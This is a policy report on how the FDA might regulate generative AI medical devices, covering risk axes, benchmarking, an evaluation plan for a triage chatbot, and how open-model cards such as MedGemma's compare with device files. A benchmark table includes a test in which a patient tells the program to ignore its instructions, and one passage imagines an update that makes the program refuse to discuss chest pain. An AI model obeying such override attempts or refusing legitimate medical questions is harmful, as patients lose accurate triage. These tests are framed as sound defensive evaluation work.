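The third example is invented; the others come from the FDA. A function lower in the table isn't always riskier, because the consequences also matter. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department ranks high in risk, although the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software does both on its own.

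Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. A function for patients might rank higher than the same function for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the two axes resemble the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. In the earlier estimate for Disease X, the probability of harm depended on how often clinicians acted on a wrong result. If software acts on its own, nobody is there to reject the result. For the triage program, the company would state in the intended use that a nurse approves every draft, and justify the program's place on both axes in the risk file. It would also need evidence that nurses catch bad drafts.

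### Testing a device as medicine tests doctors

Medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors through exams, supervised practice and later checks, without testing them on every patient they might meet. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach to generative devices. It would start with benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of standard tests without patients. The company would test the device as users will receive it, so a high medical exam score for a supplier's model would not be enough.

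The FDA lists ten things that benchmarks could cover, and a company would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The tests in this table are invented examples for the triage program.

| What the benchmark covers | A test for the triage program |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | A patient with "heartburn" mentions jaw pain in the sixth message |
| Staying within its scope | A patient asks for a prescription, or tells the program to ignore its instructions |
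| Admitting uncertainty | The symptoms fit both a harmless and a dangerous condition |
| Clinical knowledge | A pregnant patient asks about ibuprofen |
| Gathering information | The program must ask about a head injury before advising on a headache |
| Calculation | A child's dose depends on weight, and the parent gives it in pounds |
| Communication | A patient who reads poorly has to follow the advice |
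| Consistency | The same facts arrive in a different order and wording |
| Performance across groups | Patients use different dialects or have limited English |
| Taking actions with other software | The program tries to book an appointment and the booking fails |

The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance and base its scoring on clinical guidelines or expert review. The graders should be independent of both the company and the model's developer, even if a language model does the grading. Public test sets are convenient, but they may have leaked into the foundation model's training data and can become too easy to separate good devices from mediocre ones.

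Clinical confirmation would follow, and the FDA is considering five methods, roughly in order of rigor and of how much they expose patients:

- running the device on past messages from real patients
- running it silently alongside normal care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, in some cases a randomized trial

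Not every device would need a prospective study. When there is no single right answer, the company might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. If the median nurse misses one emergency in 50, a program that also misses one in 50 would meet the median standard but might fail the consensus standard.

Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that manufacturers already do, and wonders whether new names will help. Lenz also notes that the FDA doesn't discuss how a company should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. This is a serious gap, because "the advice must be safe" can't serve as a pass mark until someone has defined which errors count and how many are tolerable.

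### An evaluation plan for the triage program

The company should first sort errors by the harm they could do. Four classes are probably enough:

- Critical: the draft would delay care for an emergency, or contains an instruction that could itself cause serious harm.
- Serious: the draft is not urgent enough for a problem short of an emergency, or invents a fact about the patient.
- Over-escalation: the draft sends someone to the emergency department without good reason.
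- Minor: the wording is unclear, but this would not affect care.

Over-escalation needs a separate class because a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency. The rest of the plan might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What the company decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Cases | 400 emergencies and 400 other problems, from clinics that supplied no development data, plus clinician-written cases for rare emergencies |
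| Patients' replies | A fixed fact sheet for each case, from which a script answers the program's questions |
| Repeated runs | Ten fresh conversations per case, or 8,000 drafts in total |
| Graders | Two emergency clinicians who work separately, and a third who settles disagreements |
| Limit on missed emergencies | Critical errors in at most three of the 400 emergency cases, counting a case as failed if any of its ten drafts has one |
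| Limit on over-escalation | At most 28 of the other 400 cases, judged by the first draft |
| Stopping rule | Stop and record a failure at the fourth failed emergency case; never stop early for success |

The limit of three is based on the number of cases. The program has only about a 4% chance of passing if 2% of emergencies would produce at least one critical error in ten runs, and about an 86% chance if the true share is 0.5%. For over-escalation, 28 of 400 is 7%, and the upper end of the 95% interval is just under 10%.

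Running each of the 400 emergency cases ten times shows what kind of error the program makes, though the 4,000 drafts don't count as 4,000 independent cases. Suppose clinicians find 20 critical errors in those drafts. If all 20 come from two cases that fail every time, the program has a specific gap, perhaps in recognizing one kind of stroke. If they come from 20 different cases that each fail once, the program makes rare, unpredictable mistakes. The average risk is the same, but only the second program would fail under the limit of three. The plan should therefore also block release if any emergency case fails in at least half its runs, until the company has found and fixed the cause.

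After any fix, including a change to the prompts, the company repeats the test on new cases.

Clinician grading is expensive. The two clinicians will need about 290 hours in total to read all the emergency drafts and the first draft for each of the less urgent cases, at two minutes a draft. Innolitics suggests having people grade 1,000 reports and then training a language model to grade the rest, with engineers and radiologists auditing it against acceptance rates above 95%. That is reasonable for common errors but not for missed emergencies. If critical errors occur in 0.5% of drafts, a grader that passed every draft would agree with the clinicians 99.5% of the time while missing every critical error. In this plan, a language model could grade the remaining 3,600 drafts for the less urgent cases, and clinicians would review any that it flagged.

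The company also has to find out how nurses handle bad drafts. It could ask 20 nurses to each review 30 drafts in a simulated queue, with a critical error planted in six of the drafts. If the nurses caught 108 of the 120 errors, they would have missed one in ten. If 0.5% of emergency drafts contained a critical error, about one emergency in 2,000 would end in dangerous advice. The real figure could be worse, because frequent planted errors keep nurses alert, as enriched cases do for readers in a reader study.

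A shadow deployment could then show whether the program works on real messages. If 5% of 2,000 messages were emergencies and the program made no critical errors in those 100 cases, the true error rate for emergencies could still be as high as about 3%. The company should therefore use this stage to find unexpected problems and use the larger benchmark to estimate the error rate. Once nurses can see the drafts, the company should suspend the program if a nurse sends a patient a draft with a critical error, and resume only after an investigation.

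### More monitoring in exchange for less testing

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the company monitors the device more closely afterward. The company might periodically repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. A 510(k) file often contains no monitoring plan today, but under this approach the plan would become a central part of the evidence, with the benchmark results as its baseline.

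Innolitics strongly favors lighter testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. This is true of common failures, but rare ones are harder to find. Suppose clinicians review 200 random triage conversations a month, 5% of them emergencies, and the program makes a critical error in 2% of emergencies. The reviewers would see one such error every five months on average, and by then a busy program might have made many more. A company that wants a lighter test before release should have to show how quickly its monitoring would detect the most important errors.

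Monitoring is better suited to catching a supplier's unannounced update. Innolitics has proposed running a fixed set of tests every night. If an update made the triage program refuse to discuss chest pain, the manufacturer would know by morning. The manufacturer should also negotiate a contract that keeps the device on a named version of the model and requires the supplier to give notice of any change.

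The FDA is considering a voluntary master file to help device manufacturers that lack information about a supplier's model. The supplier would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, training data and known failures in health care, along with the supplier's promises to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a device company could refer to the file in its own submission. The file would not authorize the model for any use, and the company would still have to prove that its device works. Suppliers have little incentive to take part, and the FDA acknowledges this by asking what would make such a file useful.

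### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter dated October 19, gives the most detailed business position. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, with worked examples. It worries that the grid could become an unofficial classification system, and that a small difference in wording could lead to much heavier requirements. Companies would then design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. This concern seems realistic, because changing one phrase can change the result under the FDA's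 rules for decision support.

The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that tells a patient to change a medication immediately. The distinction is fair, but it depends on a clinician seeing the output in time. When no clinician does, the patient's limited ability to spot an error is a good reason for stricter testing.

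The Chamber's other main objection is to the word "competency". It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, without implying that the software has general, human-like ability. The tests might be much the same, since the FDA would also choose them according to the intended use. But the word still matters, because a hospital could easily take "competent" to cover tasks that nobody tested.

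Companies already selling AI seem less worried. In interviews with MedTech Dive, Aidoc's chief executive called specific guidance helpful but not critical, and UpDoc's chief executive praised the paper. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that until the FDA clarifies its requirements, many other firms are staying with administrative tools and similar products that avoid its review.

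Some of the people MedTech Dive interviewed want stricter oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring because current standards are "still looser than they should be". Owens said vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well but don't always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even if their makers don't market them for health.

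Abinader's proposal goes well beyond the discussion paper, which covers only medical devices, but it addresses a gap in the present rules. The company with the triage program would need a long device file, while a general chatbot could give the same patient similar advice without one. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health.

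Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates products, and a license-like exam for software could blur the two roles. Lenz thinks the ideas for design and testing before release fit the FDA's existing processes, but that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA has previously suggested that later data could make up for uncertainty at authorization, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept that in practice.

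At a conference in Boston, officials from the FDA and its UK counterpart, the MHRA, discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. If the two agencies agreed on shared benchmarks, a company could run one set of tests for both markets. It would still have to add British cases, because a triage program would make a critical error if it told a patient in the UK to call 911 instead of 999.

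## How device files compare with the documentation of open models

A company that builds a device on someone else's foundation model depends on the model developer's documentation. For an open-weight model, this is usually a public model card. Anyone can read the card and download the weights (the trained parameters), but they may still be unable to tell which patients' X-rays were in the training data.

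### Where model cards and datasheets came from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card describes the model, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data used to train and test it, and its performance. The main innovation was reporting results by group and by combinations of groups, such as older women. One example card gave a smile detector's error rates by age and gender.

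Timnit Gebru and colleagues had made a similar proposal for data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet of operating characteristics. A dataset's creators would explain why they collected it, who or what is in it, how they cleaned and labeled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Model cards and datasheets are both voluntary, and developers complete them for their own work. The FDA's example card is based on the model card, and much of what the agency asks about data would fit in a datasheet.

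### What open models disclose today

Developers post most open models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The text on a model's page is its model card, which often includes a few machine-readable fields for the license, the training datasets and the model it derives from. Hugging Face offers a template for the card, but developers can leave most of it blank.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models on the site on January 11, 2026 had some kind of model card, but the cards varied widely in quality and structure. Safety-related keywords were common in cards from Meta and Google and rarer in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers left Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen out of their count of such policies because neither the cards nor the licenses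 refer to it.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scores 100 model cards by topic. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, about 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how someone might understand the model's reasoning. The cards are evidently most useful to engineers who want to run the model. Still, they report some measure of performance far more often than FDA summaries do, since at most a quarter of those summaries give sensitivity.

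A stricter format does not by itself supply missing information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used Hugging Face pages to generate AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components, datasets and licenses. The files had all the required structure but limited AI-specific information, because the pages often lacked it.

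The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than model cards. For the first edition, in October 2023, researchers gathered public information on ten companies, scored it against 100 indicators and let the companies dispute the results. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, and some disclosed facts they had never published before. The average score then fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and training data remained among the weakest areas. The index includes companies that don't release their models' weights, so it is only a rough guide to open models. Its results suggest that companies disclose more when asked specific questions, but can stop doing so if the law doesn't require it.

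### What counts as open

A model with downloadable weights can still be closed in other respects. The *Model Openness Framework* (2024), by Matt White and colleagues, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights, a model card, a data card, a technical report and evaluation results, all under open licenses. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the highest adds the training data.

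The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights and the code, and describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release data that it can't legally share, such as medical records. Critics object that nobody can fully study a model without its training data.

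The open-source definition's requirement is very close to the FDA draft's standard that a competent practitioner should be able to produce an equivalent model. However, the description is public under the open-source definition, while a device company sends its description to the FDA in confidence.

### The European duties and their exemption

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed four documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. They must:

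- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A voluntary code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form for the first two. The form marks which items are for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Little of this information has to be made public.

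Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the license allows free access, use, modification and distribution, and if the weights, architecture and information on use are public. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the act treats as posing systemic risk. All providers still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

Oddly, the exemption may leave a device company with a stronger legal claim to information about a closed model than about an open one. It is based on the idea that openness already gives people what they need, which is true of the architecture but much less so of the training data. The public summary mainly serves copyright holders and is unlikely to give patients' ages or the make of X-ray machine.

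### The two kinds of documentation side by side

| | Device file | Documentation of an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that one product is safe and effective for its intended use | To help developers choose, run and adapt a model |
| Legal force | Law and special controls require some of it; guidance recommends the rest | Mostly voluntary, apart from the EU duties; license terms bind users by contract |
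| Audience | FDA reviewers, with labeling for users and a summary for the public | Anyone |
| Intended use | A condition, a group of patients and a setting | A broad field, with examples of tasks |
| Training data | Sites, dates, size, demographics and labeling method | The names of some datasets |
| Test data | Patients from separate sites, with a plan fixed in advance | Mostly public benchmarks, sometimes with internal ones |
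| Performance by subgroup | Recommended, and compulsory for some device types | Central to the 2019 proposal, but optional |
| Changes | A new submission, an authorized plan or a recorded reason for needing neither | Release notes, if the developer writes them |
| Access to weights | None for the public | Anyone who accepts the license |
| Who checks | The FDA, before sale for most devices | Nobody before release; anyone afterward |

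Neither kind of documentation can replace the other. A researcher who suspects that an open model misses pneumothorax in women can download the model and test it on a few hundred X-rays. An outsider who wants to know why Viz HCM misses hypertrophic cardiomyopathy more often in women than in men needs the manufacturer's cooperation.

An open model's weights contain no record of who labeled the images, how many patients the developer excluded, or whether engineers saw the test results before choosing a threshold. An FDA reviewer can ask about all of these.

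### Building a device on MedGemma

Suppose the pneumothorax company wants its software to draft the findings section of each X-ray report for a radiologist to correct, and in early 2026 it chooses MedGemma 1.5, a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model that Google released on January 13. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) describes such models as starting points for developers. The company doesn't need MedGemma for its existing flag, because Google recommends a separate image model for tasks that involve no text.

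A company that builds a device on an open model should read the license before the model card. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), for example, companies that distribute a product based on one of the models must seek any regulatory authorization the law requires. They must also give customers a copy of the terms, include Google's use restrictions in their own contracts and mark any files they have modified. Google offers no warranty, and the distributor must cover Google's legal costs if the product injures someone.

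One clause of the agreement bars the company from using the model in any way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer". If Google reasonably decides that this is likely, it can end the agreement, and the company must then delete every copy of the model, including its own adapted versions. Hospitals could lose the report-drafting function for reasons unrelated to its safety. The company should ask Google about the clause before filing and plan how hospitals would work without the function.

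Google's model card for MedGemma 1.5, reproduced on Hugging Face's *medgemma-1.5-4b-it* page, is longer and more specific than many model cards. The table compares the card and the model's terms of use with the parts of a device file described in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance.

| Part of the FDA file | What Google provides | What the company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Device description | The model's input and output formats | The whole product, including its users, workflow and compatible X-ray machines |
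| User interface and labeling | A list of the model's limitations | Screens, instructions and warnings for radiologists |
| Risk assessment | A short account of its safety tests, without figures | Hazards such as an invented finding, with controls and evidence that they work |
| Data management | Names of public datasets and a line on each private one | A full account of its own data, and a statement of what it couldn't learn about Google's |
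| Model description | The general architecture and input limits | Its prompts, tuning method, loss function and settings |
| Validation | Benchmark scores | An independent test of the finished device, including radiologists' corrections |
| Performance monitoring | Nothing | A plan for each hospital |
| Cybersecurity | Nothing | A threat analysis, a component list and proof that the weights are genuine |
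| Public summary | Text that the company can cite | The summary itself |

Google's documentation gives the company a start on several parts of the device file but completes none of them. Google says on its overview page, *MedGemma*, that the model is not "yet clinical-grade", and warns in the model card that outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. The company therefore has to support its intended use entirely with its own evidence.

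### What the benchmark scores leave out

The card has dozens of scores, but none by age or sex, and no confidence intervals. For chest X-rays, it mainly reports the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

On CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays, MedGemma 1.5 scored 48.2 out of 100. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 33% would score about 48 while raising many false alarms. A model with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 90% would get about the same score while missing two-thirds of patients with the condition. The score is also an average over five conditions that the card doesn't list, so the company can't tell whether it covers pneumothorax.

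Some of the tests are very small. On a set of 25 questions about African health care, the score rose from 52% in the first version to 56% in version 1.5, a difference of one question. The 95% interval for the 56% score is about 37% to 73%.

MedGemma converts every image to 896 by 896 pixels. If the X-ray detector is 43 centimeters wide, each pixel covers almost half a millimeter, and the edge of a small collapsed lung may appear only as a very fine line. The company should therefore test the model on small collapses and report those results separately.

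The card also contradicts itself. Google reports a score for comparing a patient's current X-ray with an earlier one, but later states that nobody has evaluated MedGemma on tasks involving multiple images. The same sentence appears in Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, so it is probably left over from the earlier version. Similarly, Google lists medical harms among the subjects of its safety tests but names only child safety, content safety and representational harms in the results. A device company would most want to know about medical harms. An FDA reviewer could ask a manufacturer about such points, but nobody has to answer such questions about a model card.

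### Undisclosed data and contaminated tests

MedGemma 1.5 is based on Gemma 3, a general model that Google trained on what the model card calls "a large corpus of text and code data". Google then added medical data, including MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. The card describes the private datasets more briefly. For instance, it describes one as CT scans from a network of US outpatient centers, without naming the network or giving the number of patients.

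This makes it hard for the company to show that its test is independent. Contamination occurs when a model has already seen test cases, or information about them, during training. Suppose the company takes test X-rays of 600 patients with pneumothorax from a public collection, and 120 of them were in the pre-training data with their reports. (The numbers are invented.)

| Test patients | Collapses found | Sensitivity | 95% interval (Wilson) |
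|---|---|---|---|
| 120 already seen in training | 120 | 100% | 96.9% to 100% |
| 480 new | 384 | 80% | 76.2% to 83.3% |
| All 600 | 504 | 84% | 80.9% to 86.7% |

If the acceptance criterion is a lower limit of at least 80%, the device passes on all 600 patients, but this overall result does not show that it would fail on the new patients alone.

Contamination is difficult to detect from published scores. MedGemma 1.5 scored 89.5 on MIMIC-CXR, which was among its training sources, and 48.2 on CheXpert, which is not on the list of public training sets. Differences in the patients, conditions or labels, rather than contamination, probably explain most of this gap, because Gemma 3, which did not have the additional medical training, shows a similar one (81.2 and 32.6).

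Google advises developers to test on data that are not publicly available. The device company can go further and use X-rays taken after January 13, 2026, which are too recent for the released model to have trained on. It should also avoid testing at the Boston hospital, which supplied training data.

Using new X-rays avoids repeated images but not confounding, so the company still has to test enough patients on each type of machine. The file should state what Google has disclosed, what remains unknown and which tests reduce the resulting uncertainty. It is not yet clear how much of this uncertainty reviewers will accept.

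### What version pinning solves

One clear advantage of an open-weight model over a model that a supplier runs on its own servers is that the company can download a particular version, keep it and use it in every test and every device sold, which is called version pinning. The company records where it got the files and calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The source matters because anyone can repost a model. The Hugging Face page for version 1.5 mentioned above is one user's copy, and a faithful copy of the card doesn't prove that the weights are unaltered.

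MedGemma's history shows why pinning a model version is worthwhile. The first version, released on May 20, 2025, lacked a marker for the end of an image, which slightly degraded its performance on tasks that combined images and text. Google fixed this on July 9. A company that always used the latest files could have changed models partway through its final test. Pinning the first version would have prevented this, but the fault would have remained until someone read the release notes, so a company that pins a version also needs a procedure for reviewing updates.

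A newer version of a model can be worse at some tasks. Between versions 1 and 1.5 of Google's model, accuracy on questions about synthetic patient records rose from 67.6% to 89.6%, but the score on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, fell from 72.3 to 59.7. Google attributes the fall to less tuning for SLAKE's question format and thinks further training might reverse it. A company whose product uses the model to answer similar questions would have to test this itself.

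The device's behavior can change even if the model's weights stay the same. Google warns that MedGemma may be more sensitive to the wording of a prompt than Gemma 3, and advises developers to validate prompt changes as thoroughly as any other adaptation. The device manufacturer should therefore lock the prompts, the software that runs the model, the numerical precision and the settings that control random word choice, as well as the weights.

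Google can update its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which is part of the contract for using the models, so a manufacturer's use that is acceptable today might not be later.

Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) calls it Google's most advanced open model for health care. It is based on Gemma 4 and comes in a large version for servers and a small one for phones and laptops. Google has published no accuracy scores for a compressed, offline version of the small model, according to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026).

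The company doesn't have to switch. Switching would replace the main component of its device, and a PCCP written for retraining version 1.5 would almost certainly not cover that. Compression changes the numbers in a model, so a company that wanted the offline version would have to test that version rather than rely on results from the full one. It would also need test X-rays that Google could not have used to train MedGemma 2.

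### What open models could borrow from device files

Open model developers could start with facts that only they have. For each medical dataset, a model card could give the number of patients, their ages and sexes, the dates, the equipment and how people labeled the images. If Google collected this information once, each company that builds on MedGemma would not have to ask for it separately or do without. A missing fact affects many people because, according to Faisal, developers have downloaded the MedGemma family more than 10 million times and published over 1,000 models derived from it.

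Model cards could also report confidence intervals and results by patient group for the tests the developer has already run. This takes little extra work if the data include patients' age and sex.

A general model has no single intended use, so its developer can't test it as a device. This usual objection is a good reason not to demand a complete device file, but it doesn't apply to a description of the training data. The burden of documentation is a more serious objection for volunteers and small research groups, since a university team that had to prepare a long data file might not release its model. A reasonable compromise would be to expect more documentation from large companies and for models that developers promote for medical use.

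Developers may also disclose less to avoid being treated as device manufacturers. Google's terms show that it wants to avoid this status. The more evidence it publishes about how well MedGemma finds a particular disease, the more its documentation could look like a claim that the model is a diagnostic product. The FDA could reduce this concern by stating that a developer does not become a device manufacturer by factually documenting a component without making a claim about its use in patients.

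### What device files could borrow from open models

Release notes would be the easiest thing for device companies to copy. Google's notes for MedGemma give the date of each change and describe the 2025 fault. A public page for each device could list changes and faults in the same way, along with the device's current sensitivity and specificity.

Device companies could also publish key facts in a machine-readable format, so that a hospital could compare 20 products without reading 20 summaries. But as the bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues studied illustrate, a standard format only makes missing information easier to count, and someone still has to require companies to provide it.

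Whether to require access to the model is a much harder question. If device companies released their weights, researchers could look for groups of patients for whom a product works badly, and hospitals could test it on their own patients before buying it. But releasing the weights would also make the product easier to copy or attack, which is a strong reason not to require it.

Outsiders can still measure accuracy without the weights. A company could let an independent laboratory run the finished device on a private set of X-rays, with access only to its inputs and outputs, and publish the results, including those for small patient groups. Someone would have to pay for the test set and replace it regularly, since reuse can inflate results. The company would also have to give up any say in which results the laboratory published.
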